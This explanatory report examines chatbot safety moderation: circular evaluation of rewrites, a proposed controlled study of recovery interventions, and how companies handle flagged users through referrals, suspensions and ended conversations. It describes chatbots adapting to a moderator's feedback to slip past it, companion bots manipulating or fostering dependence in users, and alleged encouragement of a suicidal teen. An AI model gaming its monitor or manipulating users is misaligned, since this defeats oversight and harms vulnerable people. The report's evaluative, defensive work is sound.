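A rewriting experiment is circular if the moderator that triggers the rewrite also decides whether it succeeded. Suppose a moderator misses 20% of unsafe answers, and a chatbot gets three chances to rewrite each flagged answer. Even if every rewrite is still unsafe, the moderator would pass 49% of the answers within three attempts (1 − 0.8³, assuming its errors are independent), and these would be wrongly counted as recoveries.

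The distortion is smaller when some rewrites are safe, but it remains. If half of all rewrites are safe and the moderator never flags a safe answer, 94% of answers will pass within three attempts, but only 78% will both pass and be safe. More retries let more unsafe answers pass, because the process stops as soon as the moderator mistakenly passes one.

Feedback could make this worse by showing the chatbot what to avoid. If the moderator objects that an answer names the culprit, the chatbot can describe him without using his name. Training against a moderator gives the chatbot far more opportunity to adapt to it. This may have happened with the chatbot that Alibaba's team trained on Qwen3Guard's verdicts. WildGuard rated that chatbot's answers considerably safer than a larger general-purpose model did. The larger model may have been too strict, but the gap is a good reason to use more than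 one judge.

| Experiment | What triggers the intervention | What judges the result | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verma and colleagues, answers | Their evaluator | The same evaluator; GPT-5.2 for usefulness only | Circular on safety; GPT-5.2 also wrote some of the answers |
| Verma and colleagues, tool calls | Their evaluator | Scenario labels agreed by three people | Little sign of circularity |
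| Ghosal and colleagues | Llama Guard 3 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 also suggested the steering phrases |
| Pisano and colleagues | A second copy of the chatbot | GPT-4 | The judge works from instructions similar to the critic's |
| Pandya and colleagues | The trained monitor | Outcomes in the simulator | None from grading |
| Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Checks of files and settings | None from grading |
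| Sankar and colleagues | Formal rules | The same rules; a Qwen model for other violations | The Qwen model also judged its own runs |

The evaluator in the first row comes from the company that employs Verma and colleagues. The separate rewriting model had standing instructions to meet that evaluator's eight criteria. The 97% pass rate is therefore the least convincing figure in the experiment. Verma and colleagues recommend comparing the evaluator's scores with human judgement.

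Because automatic scores are noisy, some of the 426 answers selected for scoring below 7 probably did so by chance and would have passed if the evaluator had scored them again. An experiment can measure how many by rescoring the original answers unchanged.

SafeThink uses one model to trigger the steering and a different one to grade the answers, so its main results are not directly circular. The finding that 20 fresh samples don't help is weaker, because it relies on the same safety score that triggers the steering.

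### A controlled comparison of recovery

To find out which intervention causes recovery, researchers could collect conversations in which people agree that the chatbot has just given its first unsafe answer. They would copy each conversation at that point and continue each copy with a different intervention. The copies share the same user, attack and history, so later differences come from the intervention or from chance. Running each copy several times would show how much the results vary by chance.

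| Group | What happens after the unsafe answer | What the comparison reveals |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | The user continues | How often the chatbot recovers unaided |
| Fixed refusal | The system replaces the answer in the history | Compared with no intervention: whether a refusal in the history helps |
| Fresh attempt | The chatbot answers again | Compared with no intervention: the effect of a second try |
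| Empty notice | The chatbot learns only that there was a problem | Compared with a fresh attempt: the effect of an interruption |
| Reasons | The chatbot also gets the broken rule | Compared with an empty notice: the effect of the explanation |
| Steering | The system adds a reminder to the chatbot's reasoning | Compared with a fresh attempt: the effect of the reminder |
| Removal | The system deletes the unsafe exchange | Compared with no intervention: the effect of the history |

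In the first stage, human labels would trigger every intervention, so that a moderator's mistakes couldn't affect the result. In the second stage, the researchers would pair every intervention with each of two or more moderators, which would decide when to intervene. If an intervention works well in the first stage but badly in the second, the moderators are probably flagging unsafe content too late or missing it.

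The judges should be people, or a model that had no part in flagging or rewriting, and they shouldn't know which group an answer came from. They would label every answer for several more turns. The user's messages could follow a fixed script, as in Jamil and Schmitt's test, to keep the pressure equal across groups. A simulated user who adapts to the chatbot's replies would be more realistic but harder to control. Using both would show whether a recovery lasts when the user changes tactics.

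Such a study need not be very large. If chatbots recover from 20% of their unsafe answers without intervention, researchers would need about 80 conversations per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40%, and about 290 to detect a rise to 30%. These figures assume separate samples and the usual 5% significance level, so using copies of the same conversations in every group could reduce the number needed.

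The researchers should also test each intervention on harmless conversations that the moderators wrongly flagged. For example, if a reader asks which character finds the body in chapter one of a book, the chatbot should still answer after a fresh attempt or a rewrite. If an intervention makes the chatbot refuse most of these harmless requests, an operator may have to choose another that brings fewer unsafe conversations back to safe answers but keeps the chatbot usable.

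## What happens to the user when a conversation is flagged?

After a flag, a company may explain the refusal, suggest a different question, refer the user to a crisis line, move the conversation to another model, end the conversation, have a person read it, or suspend the account. The right choice depends on why the user wrote the message, which a moderator usually can't tell. Companies describe these measures in some detail but publish little evidence on whether they work. The experiments described below used either volunteers playing a role or no people at all.

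### One message from three users

Suppose three people ask a chatbot how much of a common medicine is dangerous. One wants to poison a relative, one is thinking about suicide and one is a nurse. The table shows how each response would probably affect them, based on reasoning about what the response does, not on trials.

| Response | Person seeking harm | Person at risk | Nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
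| Explanation | Learns the limit and may rephrase | Gets little help | Can clear up the mistake |
| Redirection to a permitted question | Probably ignores it | May get safe information | May get part of what she needs |
| Crisis referral | Probably ignores it | Learns where to find help | Loses a few seconds |
| Transfer to another model | May get a less useful answer | May get a more careful answer | May get a worse answer |
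| Ended conversation | Has to start again | May feel abandoned | Loses her place |
| Suspended account | Loses access, at least on that account | Loses access when they may need it | Loses access for no reason |
| Human review | May face a justified penalty | May get help from a person | May have the mistake corrected |

Explanations and referrals barely inconvenience the nurse, so an operator can use them after a single uncertain flag. A suspension harms all three users but is appropriate only for the first, so it makes more sense after repeated flags or after a person has read the conversation. For someone at risk, a chatbot that withholds the dose, gives a crisis line and keeps talking should generally work better than one that stops responding.

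### What companies do now

If a user asks Slack's assistant, Slackbot, who their most unproductive coworker is, it declines and may redirect them by suggesting a different question. Employers can choose one of three filter settings, and only the strictest is meant to block profiling of employees.

When a user is in crisis, ChatGPT shows local crisis resources and points the user to professionals, loved ones or emergency help, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026).

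OpenAI and Anthropic both transfer some conversations to a different model, but for different reasons. Anthropic's biology checks send a request to a less capable model to limit what the user can learn. In September 2025, OpenAI said it would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a model that reasons before it answers, because such models follow its safety rules more consistently. The next month, it reported that an updated default model gave 65% to 80% fewer answers that fell short of its standards in mental-health conversations. That figure compares versions of a model, so it doesn't measure the effect of transferring conversations.

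Since August 2025, some Claude models have been able to end abusive conversations in Anthropic's chat app. Claude is supposed to do this only as a last resort, after repeated attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks it to. Anthropic instructs it not to end a conversation when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. After Claude ends a conversation, the user can't continue it but can immediately start a new one, or edit an earlier message and carry on from there. A determined user can therefore get around the feature easily, but Anthropic introduced it mainly out of concern for the possible welfare of its models. Anthropic's announcement included no figures on how often Claude ends conversations or what users do next.

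OpenAI also ends some ChatGPT conversations over concerns about violence. It has three levels of action against accounts: a warning leaves access unchanged, a suspension blocks it temporarily, and a closure is permanent. Users can appeal all three. The company says that discussing a sensitive topic doesn't by itself lead to closure, and that its decision depends on the circumstances. In a 2024 report on its moderation, OpenAI listed narrower penalties, such as stopping a user from sharing a conversation by link.

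Human reviewers can decide whether to involve someone else. Jackson (2025), in *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*, describes a system in which software flags possible self-harm, trained staff read the exchange, and the parents may then get an alert. OpenAI now also notifies parents with linked accounts if their child breaks its rules on violence, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*.

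### OpenAI's measures against child sexual abuse material

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced new measures for users who try to find child sexual abuse material through ChatGPT. ChatGPT already refused these requests, but it now also shows a warning, removes the conversation, pauses access to the account for 24 hours and refers the user to specialist support for stopping the behaviour. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that this support stays available during the pause. Repeated violations can lead to longer suspensions, account closure or a report to the authorities.

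In September 2025, OpenAI described a harsher approach of banning users and reporting them to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. With the warning and referral, the company treats some of these people as able to change and can act before banning them permanently.

The length of the suspension is less certain than the announcement suggests. According to Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests*, OpenAI's help page says suspensions happen only "in some cases" and gives no standard length. Suspended users learn by email how long theirs will last.

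According to Infobae's *ChatGPT suspenderá por 24 horas a quien busque material de abuso sexual* (2026), the measures cover personal accounts on the web and on phones, but not business or education accounts, voice mode, the desktop apps or OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. People who use ChatGPT without signing in can see the warning but have no account to suspend.

Little public evidence exists on whether the warnings work. Joel Scanlan of the University of Tasmania independently evaluated a trial of deterrent messages, but Infobae reports no results. A director of the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a charity that advised OpenAI, says its helpline often gets calls from people referred by a chatbot. So some people follow these referrals, but the calls don't show what share of users do or whether callers stop looking for the material.

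A victim describing abuse may use some of the same words as a person looking for abusive material, and warning the victim about illegal behaviour would be cruel. Kumari reports in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* that OpenAI worked with Anthropic and Google to commission guidance on how AI systems should respond when someone discloses abuse.

### How people react to different refusals

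In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how the style of a refusal affects people's opinion of it. They gave 480 people in the United States questions to ask a chatbot, each with a motive to imagine. One question asked for classic jokes, either for a light-hearted book or to turn them against a group of people. GPT-4o had written the replies in advance in five styles:

| Style | What the reply does | Participants' reaction |
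|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | Answers the question completely | Most positive |
| Partial compliance | Gives general information without usable details or an open refusal | Best of the refusals |
| Explanation | Refuses and gives the reason | In between, and slightly better than redirection |
| Redirection | Refuses and offers related information | In between |
| Direct refusal | Refuses without a reason | Most negative |

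Each participant rated eight replies on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, transparency and frustration. Four were full answers and the other four were refusals, one of each type, so each type of refusal got about 480 ratings. Compared with a full answer, partial compliance lowered the positive ratings less than half as much as a direct refusal did.

The imagined motive had almost no effect by itself. Ratings depended mainly on whether the reply matched what the participant expected. However, participants reacted worse to a refusal when they imagined a harmful motive than when they imagined a harmless one. Zheng and colleagues conclude that designers should concentrate on writing thoughtful refusals rather than detecting intent. Their results support this as a way to annoy people less, but the study didn't test whether it prevents harm.

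Partial compliance also has a drawback that may not show up in satisfaction ratings. The reply is deliberately vague and includes no notice that something was left out. A nurse might take it for a complete answer, whereas an explanation would let her say why she was asking. For someone at risk, a vague answer could be worse than an open refusal with a crisis line.

The nine chatbots the researchers examined seldom used partial compliance. This may be partly because reward models, which score replies during a chatbot's training, often ranked it last among the refusals.

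All the participants were role-playing, and each reply ended the exchange. The experiment therefore can't show whether people who receive a refusal rephrase the question, go to another chatbot or give up.

### Systems that watch companion and mental-health chats

*Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen et al., 2025) presents SHIELD, a generalist moderator for companion chatbots. It looks for five problems that ordinary policies tend to leave out, including chatbots encouraging emotional dependence, manipulating users into staying or discouraging them from seeing other people. When it finds one, it produces a warning message.

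The researchers sent 100 synthetic prompts to five chatbots; no real users took part. One researcher, an experienced psychotherapist, judged 64 of the 498 replies to be concerning. SHIELD caught 38 of these (59%) and wrongly flagged 22 acceptable ones (5%). If only 1% of replies were concerning and these rates held, about 89% of its warnings would be wrong. When the researchers used Llama Guard 4 as the monitor, it flagged none of the concerning replies, perhaps because its own categories don't cover emotional manipulation.

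Ben-Zion and colleagues report that SHIELD reduced concerning content from 12.9% to 5.2%. But the 5.2% is the 26 concerning replies that SHIELD missed, divided by 498. The calculation assumes that every warning solves the problem, so it measures detection. The test covered single exchanges, and nobody measured whether a warning changes how a lonely user feels about a companion.

*EmoAgent* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) also used simulated users, but tested longer conversations. GPT-4o played patients with depression, delusions or psychosis, who chatted with four popular characters on the companion platform Character.AI, including a sadistic villain and a manipulative chief executive. Each simulated patient completed a clinical questionnaire before and after the chat. The patient's mental state got worse in more than 34.4% of the simulations.

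EmoGuard checks the conversation every three turns for distress and distorted thinking. It then gives the character guidance on how to reply, so the user never sees a warning. Qiu and colleagues report that EmoGuard significantly reduced the rate of deterioration.

That result is promising for simulated patients but is weak evidence about real ones. The depression questionnaire covers the past two weeks, but the simulation used it to measure change over a single chat. EmoGuard also improves using conversations in which the same kind of simulated patient got worse, so it may partly learn what makes GPT-4o act distressed in that role. A trial with real people would need clinical supervision and a comparison group that talked to the same characters without EmoGuard.

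### What California requires

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts bots used only for customer service.

Under the law, an operator may let such a chatbot talk to users only if the operator maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a notification that refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. The operator must publish details of the protocol on its website.

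From July 2027, operators must also report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The report must give the number of crisis referrals and describe how the operator detects and responds to suicidal thoughts, and it can't include personal information about users. The referral count will be hard to interpret, because a high number could mean that a moderator detects distress well, that it flags song lyrics and crime fiction, or that many of the operator's users are in distress.

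### Privacy, wrongful suspensions and people at risk

Mediafax's *ChatGPT dezvoltă un sistem de verificare a vârstei* reports OpenAI's plan for suicidal users under 18, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, described in September 2025. The company would try to contact the user's parents, and the authorities if it couldn't reach them and the danger was imminent. To identify users under 18, it would estimate users' ages and sometimes ask for identification. Altman said this reduces adults' privacy but is a worthwhile trade-off.

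The case for an alert is strong when a child's life is in immediate danger. It is weaker for ambiguous messages, because a teenager who expects an alert may stop confiding in the chatbot and not turn to anyone else. An alert could also put a child in danger if a parent is causing the distress. A human reviewer can consider that possibility before contacting the family, but must read more of the conversation to do so.

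Wrongful suspensions are hard to count. A Russian news report, *Пользователи ChatGPT жалуются на внезапные блокировки аккаунтов без предупреждения* (2026), describes users who lost their accounts and chat histories without warning. One says that OpenAI rejected an appeal in about a minute. Some of these users may have been suspended for connecting through other countries rather than for anything they wrote, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of the suspensions were mistakes. In a forum post, *Banned for "Child Sexual Exploitation" (False Positive)*, a developer suspects that the ban was triggered by their own moderation bot, whose instructions listed content to delete. The claim is unverified but plausible, since a moderation policy has to name what it forbids.

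Increasing penalties gradually could address this objection. Suppose a million people each have two conversations, 1,000 of them seek harm in both, and a moderator has a 90% detection rate and a 0.5% false positive rate per conversation. Suspending everyone whose second conversation is flagged would suspend 900 of those seeking harm and about 5,000 others. If the errors are independent, suspending only people flagged in both conversations would suspend 810 and about 25 others. But the errors may not be independent, since a novelist or a nurse may be wrongly flagged for the same reason both times.

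Human review before a penalty can deal with repeated mistakes. At invideo AI, one of the first companies to use OpenAI's new image classifier, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, according to Newsroom America. An automatic ban for every flag would have meant four times as many bans. Appeals help only if the person or system deciding them considers the context, which seems unlikely when the answer arrives within a minute.

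The objection about abandonment applies most to ended conversations and suspensions, because a person who is thinking about suicide may have nobody else to talk to at the time. But letting the conversation continue can also be dangerous. The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in 2025 and alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him over several months. OpenAI later acknowledged that its safeguards work less reliably in long conversations. In October 2026, eight US states sued the company over similar claims (The Indian Express, 2026).

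An operator can stop giving dangerous help without cutting off the user. Anthropic does this through its exception for users at imminent risk, as does OpenAI through its decision to keep specialist support available during its new suspensions. Suspensions for violent threats need the same provision, because someone who threatens others may also be suicidal.
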